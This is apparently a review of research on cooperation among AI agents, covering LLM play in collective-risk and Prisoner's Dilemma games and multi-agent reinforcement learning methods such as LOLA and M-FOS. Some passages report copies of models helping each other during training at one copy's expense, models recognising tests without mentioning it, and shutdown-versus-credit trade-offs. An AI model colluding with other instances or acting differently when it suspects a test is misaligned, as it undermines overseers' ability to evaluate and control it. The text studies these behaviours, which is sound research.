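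A model has no information at the start about how its co-players will behave, so paying early may be a sensible way to find out. Paying is harder to justify once the outcome is settled. When the co-players pay nothing, that usually happens after round six, because six players can add at most 96 in the remaining four rounds and the pool holds less than the 24 it would need by then to reach the target.

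From then on, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna paid almost nothing, while Qwen and Grok paid another 12 and 11 units. The prompt does not show the running total, so some of these late payments may be arithmetic mistakes. Luna paid only 4.5 units over a whole game with the most generous co-players. "Without adaptation" therefore describes how these three models responded to risk better than how they responded to other players. For every model except Grok, the type of co-player explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments, and risk explained at most 5%, including its combined effect with co-player type. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would explain half of the variation.

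### Mixed groups and selection

Defaults that work in self-play can fail when different models play together. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target at the three risk levels used for mixed groups. With one Qwen player in place of a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen skipped its payment in the last round and left the pool just short. Groups of five Claude Haiku players and one Qwen player succeeded every time, since Claude Haiku tends to pay slightly more than its share. Gemini's exact payments would rank above Claude Haiku's small excess in self-play, but the excess protects the group against a less reliable member.

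Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these groups to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best at every risk level they examined. At 90% risk, the resulting populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini took over at 50% and 90% risk, while Qwen still did best at 10%.

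The payoffs at a risk of 90% show why population size matters. In a group of five Gemini players and one Qwen player, Qwen averages 9.5 and the others 9.2, so an agent that compares itself only with its own group will copy Qwen. But if there is one Qwen agent among 30, most Gemini agents play in groups without it and earn 20. A Gemini agent averages about 18 once the occasional group with Qwen is included, nearly twice as much as the Qwen agent. In a population made up mostly of Qwen agents, nearly every group fails and everyone averages about 2, so a Gemini newcomer loses very little by contributing its share and can spread by chance.

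These outcomes depend on which models take part. Without Gemini, Luna wins the larger population at medium and high risk. The outcomes may also depend on the prompt's wording, since Huynh and colleagues tested the mixed groups only with the original prompt.

### Concern for others, or a means to an end

Even agents that respond to their situation may cooperate for very different reasons. Perrault and Wilder point to recent incidents in which copies of OpenAI models helped one another during training runs, often at the expense of an individual copy's chance of success. If the copies valued the group's success for its own sake, they should keep helping a copy whose reward conflicts with their own, but they should stop if they helped only because they shared goals.

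Perrault and Wilder use a fictitious platform to separate concern for others from instrumental cooperation, which serves the agent's own ends. Each model instance earns credits for tasks, pays 10 credits of upkeep per round, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The model being tested chooses between two packages, which set the tasks and credits for that model and another instance.

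A gift of credits alone would not show why the model gave it, so Perrault and Wilder change one feature at a time and compare the model's choices.

| What changes | What would narrow the explanation | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether future co-players can see the choice** | More cooperation in public points to an interest in reputation | No change rules out reputation as the reason, but not shared goals |
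| **Whether the other gains credits or tasks it prefers** | Giving up preferred tasks in a single encounter points to concern, since such tasks have little further use | A refusal may mean only that the price was too high |
| **How the prompt describes the co-player, with its usefulness unchanged** | A change in behaviour points to concern that depends on who the other is | No change shows nothing |
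| **How useful the co-player is to the model** | No change counts against instrumental reasons | A change could come from either motive |

Each inference assumes something about what the change affects. For example, some prompts call the other instance the model's "continuation" and others call it a "fork" of the model. Both kinds of prompt specify the same parameters and conversation history, so the other instance should be equally useful under either name.

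GPT 5.6 Sol nevertheless distinguished a continuation of itself from a fork. It valued credits for either as highly as its own, but when it had to choose between its own survival and 10,000 credits for the other, it usually accepted shutdown for a continuation and almost never for a fork. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern for others that depends on how close those others seem. It could also be self-interest, since a model that regards its continuation as itself loses little when the present instance stops. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that AI agents may not draw a clear line between self and others, and this result is hard to interpret without one.

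Sol also gave more weight to its co-players' credits when its choices were public, which suggests that reputation mattered. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, though it put some value on keeping any co-player running, about equally in private and in public.

Claude Fable 5.1 was much more generous. It valued nearly every co-player's credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown to keep another instance running, and gave up task assignments it preferred. Making its choices public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to allow the shutdown of a co-player that spent its spare resources on video games.

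This kind of steadiness could also come from being generous by default, since an agent that gives without weighing anyone's interests would behave the same in private and in public. But Fable was not completely steady. When the prompt described a training evaluation that rewarded average credits over many runs, Fable favoured copies of itself over other models, while Sol and GLM mostly kept more for themselves.

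Reading the models' reasoning was of limited help. Perrault and Wilder could read GLM's reasoning in full, and most of its change in behaviour when choices became public came from responses that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. For Sol they had only summaries, which understated several changes in behaviour and missed others almost entirely. GLM's reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test or simulation in 19% of ordinary responses and in only 46% when the prompt said so outright, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

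Current models' dispositions change easily with framing, so Perrault and Wilder present these findings mainly as a demonstration of their methods. They expect later models to have more durable dispositions because developers will want agents that behave consistently when they work with others over long periods.

### The same game in a different format

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how much framing affects cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each model received a persona that asked it to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and adjust its strategy. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of their moves when this persona was a short paragraph, but in 23% when it was a bulleted list. Switching to the list also reduced cooperation by 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5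 and by 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only by about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The two versions differ slightly in wording. The paragraph version ends with a phrase about "staying competitive", which is a separate instruction in the list version. This extra emphasis cannot explain the whole drop, because a third version, laid out as a table, contains the same separate instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with it.

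Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the moves in moral terms, with "exploit" in place of "defect", raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Presenting the history of play as a narrative instead of a table lowered it by 6 points. No change to the history's format had a statistically reliable effect on the other models' cooperation.

Ye and colleagues also tested the models against four fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against these opponents, compared with 75 points in self-play. One likely reason is that two copies of a model react to each other's defections. But switching from the paragraph to the table changed cooperation by 59 points against the fixed strategies and only 1 point in self-play, so a tester who relied on self-play would have concluded that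 the table made no difference.

Ye and colleagues ask researchers to interpret such results by separating changes that matter to the situation from changes that should not. By this standard, an agent that weighs its circumstances should respond to the stakes and ignore formatting such as bullet points. Claude Haiku 4.5, which took part in both experiments, did nearly the opposite. Its payments barely changed between a 10% and a 90% risk of disaster, but replacing a paragraph with a list changed most of its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

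A default therefore describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt. In the collective-risk game, two rewordings of the prompt changed most models' average payments by no more than about 1 unit, but one rewording cut Grok's average from 35 to 21. The share of Qwen players who skipped the last payment ranged from 41% to 100% across the prompts that Huynh and colleagues tried.

### When a steady default could be a reasoned policy

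An agent could have good reasons for paying the same amount at every level of risk. A group of exact fair-share players fails if one of them withholds a single payment, so a player who pays reliably spares the others from having to guess. Gauthier's constrained maximisers also keep cooperating when defecting would earn them more, and nobody would call that a failure to notice the payoffs. (Whether such an agent also endorses its policy is a separate matter, which payments alone cannot reveal.)

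An agent that cooperates for a reason should stop when that reason no longer applies. When there is no risk, or when the group is already sure to reach its target, a further payment does not benefit the other players. Continuing to pay in these cases is much better evidence of a habit than paying when the risk is 10%, which a cautious or considerate agent might also do.

Even at p = 0, though, a model might pay because it has understood the task differently. The original prompt gives the group a target that it "must" reach but never specifies what the individual player should want, so a model could reasonably treat reaching the target as its assignment. Claude Haiku and Gemini fit this explanation, because they almost stopped paying at zero risk once the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered. Qwen fits it less well, since it skipped the payment that would have completed the target.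 Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one statement of the goal and none that asked players to maximise the group's payoff. They therefore cannot tell whether the models needed a clear goal of any kind or responded specifically to being asked to look after themselves.

Even without the explicit hints, the numbers in the game favour an equal split. Dividing the target of 120 by six players and ten rounds gives 2 per round, which is also the middle of the three amounts a player may pay. A model would therefore pay 20 in total whether it understood fairness, did the division or always picked the middle option. A target that did not divide so neatly would help to tell these three cases apart.

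## When agents that learn only from their own rewards come to cooperate

The language models in those games kept their defaults because losing money did not change their parameters. An agent that updates its estimates while it plays will drop behaviour that earns less than the alternative, so in a social dilemma it usually stops cooperating. This has long been the standard finding for independent learners, which learn only from their own rewards and treat other agents as part of the environment. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperative equilibria, but that they are "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that simply maximise their own reward.

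Some of the older failures to reach cooperation occurred because each agent learned only one number, its overall probability of cooperating. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* points out that many studies used agents of this kind. Such an agent cannot respond to a defection, so its co-player loses nothing by defecting.

Agents that react to the other agent's previous move can do better. Suppose Bob is more likely to cooperate after Ann cooperates than after she defects, and let r be the difference between the two probabilities. Each extra time Ann cooperates, she loses c and gains r × b on average, so she learns to cooperate more if r is above c/b and less if it is below. With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to be above 1/3. Fewer than a quarter of randomly chosen reactive strategies meet this condition, so agents that start at random will probably first learn to defect.

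### Dilemmas that take many steps

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied independent learners in games where cooperating takes more than a single move. They trained pairs of Q-learners that used neural networks instead of tables. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it.

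After 40 million steps of training, the Gathering agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. Wolfpack agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint catch was larger.

Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy, because neither game has a "cooperate" move. They classified trained policies as peaceful or aggressive by a measure such as how often the agent fired, played them against each other, and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if such a table has the payoffs of a social dilemma.

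Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aggression is the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering, because agents must hit a moving rival, while cooperation is harder in Wolfpack, because agents must coordinate the hunt. Whether independent learners cooperate therefore depends partly on which behaviour is easier to learn, which the payoff table does not show.

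### A test for stable cooperation

Geng and colleagues study games small enough to solve exactly and ask when cooperation would survive further learning. They treat the agents and their environment as one system. The state of the game, such as the last round's moves or the agents' reputations, changes quickly, while the Q-values change slowly if the learning rate is small. The game therefore settles into a long-run pattern before the Q-values have moved far.

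The test starts with a candidate profile, which prescribes an action for every agent after everything it might observe. Suppose all agents follow the profile, apart from some exploration. The value to one agent of taking action a after observing o is then

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ × Σ T(o, a, o′) × Q(o′, g(o′))

Here R(o, a) is the expected immediate reward, T(o, a, o′) is the probability of observing o′ next, and g(o′) is the action the profile prescribes after o′. The sum is over all possible next observations. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action now in terms of the values of what may follow. The agent may depart from the profile once but is assumed to follow it afterwards.

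Geng and colleagues prove that the profile is stable if the prescribed action has strictly the highest value for every agent after every observation. If another action is better after even one observation, the agents' learning cannot settle on that profile.

The proof depends on the gaps between the actions' values. Suppose that after every observation, the prescribed action's value is at least 0.8 higher than any other action's. A disturbance that shifts each estimate by less than 0.4 cannot change which action has the highest estimate, so no agent changes its behaviour. Each agent then faces a stationary environment, in which Q-learning moves its estimates back to the correct values. The same test works for actor-critic learning, in which an agent uses value estimates to directly adjust its action probabilities.

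### Why win-stay, lose-shift can last

Suppose Ann and Bob both play win-stay, lose-shift in the donation game and have been cooperating. If Ann continues, she earns b − c in this round and again in the next. If she defects once, she earns b now and 0 in the next round, when both defect. They then recover as they would from a mistake, so from the third round on she earns the same either way. Cooperating is better if

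(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b

which simplifies to

γ > c/(b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor has to be above one half. The table gives all the values for γ = 0.9.

| Last round (agent, co-player) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Prescribed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 20 | 19.2 | Cooperate |
| **D, D** | 20 | 19.2 | Cooperate |
| **C, D** | 15.2 | 18 | Defect |
| **D, C** | 15.2 | 18 | Defect |

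The prescribed action is the best one in every row. In the last two rows the co-player is about to defect, so cooperating would reduce the agent's reward by 1 and delay the return to mutual cooperation by a round.

With b = 1.5 and c = 1, a punishment that lasts one round is too small to deter Ann, however patient she is. If she defects, she gains 1 in this round, because she earns 1.5 instead of 0.5, and loses only 0.5 in the next. For the punishment to deter her, the discount factor would have to be above 2, which is impossible.

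Exploration makes the condition stricter. If each agent picks its move at random with probability ε, the discount factor has to be above c/[(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)]. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is about 0.65 when ε is 0.1 and 0.89 when ε is 0.2. When ε is above about 0.23, no discount factor is high enough, because the co-player's moves depend too little on what the agent did.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had found the same threshold without exploration. In their model, two agents take turns learning the best response to each other, and the equilibria are in general the same three that Meylahn and Schäfer describe. For other payoffs, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating, divided by the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation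 and mutual defection. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 2/2 = 1, so the strategy falls just short of meeting the threshold condition.

### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat under learning

Grim trigger needs only the earlier condition, γ > c/b. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable, but grim trigger can be if γ is above two thirds. However, a single exploratory defection ends cooperation, which resumes only if both agents cooperate by accident in the same round. If two grim trigger players each pick an action at random 1% of the time, both cooperate in only about one round in 400.

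Very patient agents may also learn to abandon grim trigger. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and both agents are defecting. If Bob explores 1% of the time, there is a 0.5% chance that he cooperates by accident in a round when Ann tries cooperating. That would restart mutual cooperation for about 200 rounds, until his next accidental defection. Mutual cooperation earns Ann 2 a round, so if she is very patient, the chance of restarting it is worth 0.005 × 200 × 2 = 2 to her, while each attempt loses her 1. She should therefore keep trying, whereas under grim trigger she would keep defecting. Trying is worthwhile only when her discount factor γ is above about 0.995, and at γ = 0.9 she gives too little weight to distant rounds.

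In Geng and colleagues' main simulation of the repeated game, the benefit was 5, the cost was 1, and the discount factor was 0.999. Exploration fell to 1%. At that level, grim trigger is stable only if the discount factor is below about 0.985, so it was not stable in this simulation. The agents learned win-stay, lose-shift.

Tit-for-tat fails the test because it is not the best response to itself. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers Ann's reward by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened before. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, she loses 1 now and gains a discounted 2.7, so she should cooperate every time, even after Bob has defected, when tit-for-tat would have her retaliate. As Usui and Ueda explain, retaliating leads to endless alternation between cooperation and defection, while cooperating right away restores mutual cooperation. If γ is below c/b, Ann should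 instead defect every time.

Either way, she does not learn tit-for-tat. If she learns to cooperate unconditionally, Bob can learn to exploit her. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes avoid this problem because they never have to retaliate. The learning test is stricter because it also covers situations that arise only through mistakes or exploration.

### Cooperation caused by too little exploration

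Agents can also cooperate because their estimates are wrong. Suppose two Q-learners play the donation game without any memory, so that neither can respond to what the other did. Defecting then earns c more in every round, and mutual defection is the only profile that passes the test. Yet Geng and colleagues find that two such agents can settle into cooperating most of the time if they start with the same high estimates and if

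ε < 1 − √(c/b)

With b = 3 and c = 1, this happens when the exploration rate is below about 42%. At a rate of 10%, cooperating is the agents' preferred move about 97% of the time.

While the agents cooperate, they update their estimates for cooperating constantly, but their estimates for defecting only when they explore. The occasional defection against a cooperator earns 3, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until it overtakes the estimate for cooperating. Because the agents started alike, both switch to defection together. They then earn nothing, so the estimate for defecting falls fast. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes, because they rarely cooperate, so it is soon higher again, and they switch back. Each agent has mostly defected while the other was defecting too, so its estimate never reflects how much it would earn by defecting alone. With more exploration, the agents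 update both estimates at similar rates and the effect disappears.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that researchers consider such partial cooperation an artifact of the agents' lack of memory. An observer who sees only a 97% preference for cooperating could easily mistake it for reciprocity. To check, the observer could hold one agent's behaviour fixed and measure what the other earns by defecting. A defector would earn 1 more per round than by cooperating against a memoryless cooperator, but less overall against win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9.

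### Reputation, environments and groups

Defection can reduce an agent's later rewards even if its co-player never retaliates. In a large population, two agents may never meet again, but later partners can know how each has behaved. Geng and colleagues give every agent a good or bad reputation. Under a rule called image scoring, an agent gains a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. Partners see its reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good.

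Suppose everyone cooperates with partners they take to be good and defects against the rest. An agent that defects on a good partner saves c now, but its next partner withholds b with probability q. Cooperation is stable if the discounted loss γqb is greater than c, or

γq > c/b

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, partners have to see an agent's reputation more than 37% of the time.

This result assumes that agents always defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones. Under image scoring, an agent also gains a good reputation by helping a bad partner. An agent free to choose how to treat bad partners would therefore learn to help everyone, as Ann does against tit-for-tat. Other rules avoid this by letting a good agent keep its good reputation when it defects against a bad one. Geng and colleagues test a well-known set of such rules, called the leading eight. All eight can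 sustain cooperation when every reputation is visible, exploration is rare and γ is above c/b.

Agents can learn to cooperate without any information about each other if their environment responds to what they do. Suppose the benefit of cooperation is b_A in a productive environment and b_B, which is lower, in a degraded one. After mutual cooperation the next round is productive, and after any defection it is degraded. If both agents usually cooperate in either environment, one that defects saves c now and receives b_B instead of b_A in the next round. Cooperation in both environments is therefore stable, when exploration is rare, if

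γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

If cooperation costs 1 and yields a benefit of 3 in the intact environment and 1.5 in the degraded one, unconditional cooperation is stable only when the discount factor is above two thirds. If the degraded environment still yields 2.5, no discount factor is high enough, because the damage is too small to deter defection. Unconditional cooperation can never be stable in the ordinary repeated donation game because defectors go unpunished, but here defection degrades the environment and so reduces the defector's later benefits.

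The same idea works less well in larger groups. In a public goods game, each of k agents can contribute c to a pool, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally among all k. Suppose r is r_A in a productive environment and r_B in a degraded one. Each defector adds 1/k to the chance that the environment degrades, and it recovers only if everyone cooperates. A lone defector in the productive environment gains c(1 − r_A/k), but with probability 1/k it costs itself c(r_A − r_B) in the next round. Cooperating is better if

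k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

This is also enough to make agents cooperate in the degraded environment if γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. Geng and colleagues ran simulations with r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, which puts the limit on group size at about 4.4. Groups of three or four can sustain cooperation, but groups of five cannot, because each member has too little influence on the environment.

Agents that cooperate only while the environment is productive, and defect once it has degraded, can sustain cooperation in larger groups. At γ = 0.9, the limit on group size rises from about 4.2 to 19. But as with grim trigger, a single exploratory defection can lead to lasting defection.

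### How learners get out of defection

Mutual defection also passes the stability test in the repeated donation game, and in the changing environments when exploration is rare. Agents that start out defecting may therefore never reach cooperation, even where it is stable. In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, however, agents that initially preferred defection often learned to cooperate. The stability test cannot explain this, because it describes how agents learn on average, and agents near mutual defection move back towards it on average.

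Agents that learn only from their own rewards can come to cooperate by chance, because they learn from limited samples and a few lucky encounters can make cooperation look better than it is on average. If an agent updates its values after each batch of B interactions, the random part of the update is roughly proportional to 1/√B, so making the batch four times as large roughly halves it.

Geng and colleagues show the effect in a Stag Hunt, a milder game in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Both mutual outcomes are stable. When exploration is rare, the rate at which agents leave defection scales roughly as exp(−B/16α), and the rate at which they leave cooperation as exp(−4B/α), where B is the batch size and α is the learning rate. With small batches, agents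 therefore leave defection much sooner and then tend to stay in cooperation. With other payoffs the same noise can favour defection, for example if mutual cooperation yields only slightly more than exploiting a cooperator.

Agents on sparse networks also started cooperating sooner, because they had fewer neighbours and so learned from smaller samples. Sparse networks help in models of evolution too, but there it is because cooperators form clusters.

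Bertrand and colleagues prove that some learners will reach cooperation from constant defection. They study two copies of a Q-learner that share one table and remember one round. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, and without exploration, the process could go like this:

1. Both copies defect and earn 0, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls. Once it drops below their starting estimate for cooperating, say 5, they both cooperate.
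2. They still have a high estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, so they defect again. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 9.5.
3. If their untested estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is higher, say 15, they eventually try that too. Its true value is 20, so they keep cooperating and have learned win-stay, lose-shift.

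The process depends on optimistic starting values, which take the place of exploration. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the process also works with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. In their experiments, cooperation disappeared when exploration reached 20%. Neural-network Q-learners followed a similar path after initial training against a random co-player.

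The proof also requires the two copies to switch at the same moment. If Ann alone tried cooperating, she would lose 1 and might conclude that cooperating is worse. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time, although they keep changing strategies. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if several competitors used them, which is consistent with the programs having learned to cooperate.

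Differences between learners can have an effect similar to that of chance. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* simulates 2,500 agents that repeatedly adjust their strategies in whatever direction most improves their payoff against the whole population. The agents ended up defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but playing generous tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied widely around the same average.

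In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. But where learning rates varied, some slow learners were still likely to reciprocate cooperation at that point, which made it worthwhile for others to cooperate too. Varying the learning rates only after this stage was too late to help. Small random changes to the agents' updates also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but two agents with such changes still ended up defecting.

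### Learning which strategy to use

Agents can also learn which strategy to use, instead of learning each move separately. Geng and colleagues let agents choose among 100 reactive strategies in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and reinforced each strategy according to its long-run payoff against the population. The agents chose at random at first. Constant defection then became the most common choice, until tit-for-tat replaced it. Later, a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives about a quarter of defections became the most common.

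After that the population kept cycling between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the co-player's last move. All players occasionally make mistakes, and generous tit-for-tat players sometimes punish each other for them, so they average 3.84 among themselves. Unconditional cooperators average 3.92 against them, so unconditional cooperation spreads. Anti-tit-for-tat then spreads because it earns 4.93 against unconditional cooperators. As it does, generous players regain the advantage, since they earn 1.61 against it while unconditional cooperators lose 0.89.

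No strategy is stable here, but the agents almost always cooperate throughout the cycle. A population can therefore keep cooperating without its members ever settling on one strategy.

### Patience in larger games

These calculations are possible because the agents observe very little. An agent that remembers one round has only 16 strategies if it does not randomise. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) considers agents that remember two rounds, which have 65,536 such strategies. With three rounds there are about 18 billion billion. The agents in Gathering saw a colour image of their surroundings, so they had far too many possible strategies for anyone to list them and solve the equations for each one.

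More patience can also make agents less cooperative in such games. In every game that Geng and colleagues use to show the value of patience, defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss, so agents with a higher discount factor have more reason to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking a rival takes time now but lets the attacker have the apples to itself later. Patient agents remained peaceful only when apples were very plentiful, because one agent could not collect them all. Raising the discount factor to encourage cooperation could therefore make agents more aggressive.

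## How agents that anticipate each other's learning reach cooperation

An independent learner adjusts to its co-player without considering that the co-player is also adjusting to it. But if Bob is learning, how Ann treats him now affects which strategy he will use later. Opponent shaping means acting to steer how a learning co-player's behaviour changes (in this field, "opponent" means any co-player, even a friendly one). It gives Ann a reason to reward Bob's cooperation now so that he cooperates more later.

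### Looking one step ahead

Researchers call independent learners naive. A naive learner calculates the gradient of its own expected return, the direction in which a small change to its parameters would raise that return the most, and takes a step that way. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, which adds a second term to this step so that Ann maximises the return she would get after Bob takes one naive learning step.

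Let θ₁ and θ₂ be Ann's and Bob's parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. Bob's naive step is η∇₂V₂, where η is his step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to his parameters. For small steps, Ann's update is

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is Ann's step size. The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how Ann's return would change if Bob's parameters changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in Ann's parameters would alter what Bob learns. Their product is what Ann gains by influencing his next step.

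Ann and Bob play a long donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and no discounting. Bob cooperates half the time, whatever Ann does. Ann cooperates with probability p = 0.6 after he cooperates and q = 0.4 after he defects. Cooperating therefore earns Bob an average of 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 but costs him 1, so he is learning to defect. The table gives Ann's updates to p and q, omitting the common factor δ.

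| | Change in p | Change in q |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive term** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Shaping term** | +8.4η | −8.4η |
| **Total if η = 0.1** | +0.34 | −1.34 |

The naive term is −0.5 for both p and q because each situation arises half the time and cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1. The shaping term multiplies two numbers. The first is 2.8, Ann's gain per round from more cooperation by Bob (the benefit of 3 minus 0.2 for reciprocating). The second is 3, the rate at which Bob's incentive to cooperate grows as p rises or q falls. With the naive term alone, Ann would lower both probabilities. With the shaping term, she raises p and lowers q, which moves her towards tit-for-tat. Once p exceeds q by more than one third, Bob starts learning to cooperate.

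*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the derivative also splits into a direct term and a shaping term when Ann tries to influence Bob's beliefs instead of his parameters. LOLA leaves out another part of the derivative, which reflects how Ann's own change alters what Bob's step is worth to her. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores this part to make learning more stable.

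Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour.

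### What LOLA assumes about its co-player

To use LOLA, Ann needs Bob's payoffs and his parameters, or at least an estimate of them, and she has to assume that he learns by naive gradient steps of a known size. If he learns in another way, she is trying to influence a step he will not take.

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This can be disastrous in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in a version where a crash gives each player −100. Against a naive learner, LOLA did well by driving straight until the learner gave way. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86 each because both kept driving straight.

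An obvious fix is to have Ann assume that Bob uses LOLA too. But then Bob should assume that Ann assumes this, and so on without end. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) prove in *COLA* that if this sequence of increasingly sophisticated agents converges, then under some technical conditions the result is two agents that predict each other's updates correctly. The sequence does not always converge. In one simple game, when the assumed learning rate was high, the error in the agents' predictions grew from 128 for ordinary LOLA to more than 131,000 at the sixth level of the sequence, though it shrank towards zero when the rate was low.

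Willi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks directly to produce mutually consistent updates. The resulting agents earned close to the best possible total in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did not learn tit-for-tat, which LOLA had learned with its inconsistent assumptions. They could also move away from stable outcomes where ordinary learners would settle, a fault that earlier researchers had blamed on LOLA's inconsistency. Consistent assumptions are therefore not enough to explain or guarantee reciprocity.

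### Shaping over many updates

LOLA also looks only a short way ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move in this game is a choice of strategy for an entire repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, after which the co-player updates its own strategy and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over 100 such updates, so it doesn't need a formula for how the co-player learns. In the matrix games, though, it receives the co-player's current strategy as input.

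The table gives average payoffs per round from Lu and colleagues' experiments, again with −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA** | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| **LOLA** | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| **M-FOS** | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| **M-FOS** | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
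| **M-FOS** | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner does worse against M-FOS than it would by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperating often. It then alternates between defection and something like extortion, which makes cooperating the co-player's best response but gives the extortioner the larger share. The learner changes its strategy in small steps, so M-FOS can profit from the learner's cooperation before the learner has learned to stop. Against a co-player that always finds the best response immediately, M-FOS settles on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

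The result against LOLA is less certain than it looks, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both earned about −1.03, which is close to mutual cooperation. Still, M-FOS did exploit LOLA with one of the methods. Foerster and colleagues had found that a more sophisticated LOLA agent gained nothing by trying to exploit an ordinary one, but had warned that a broader search might find a way.

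Two M-FOS agents cooperated only after Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

### Why extortioners need naive partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues explain why this schedule works. They call an agent learning-aware if it trains on sequences of several games, long enough to observe how its co-players' behaviour changes between games. Even agents that started out always defecting learned extortion when trained against naive learners. Two of these extortioners then trained against each other and became cooperative.

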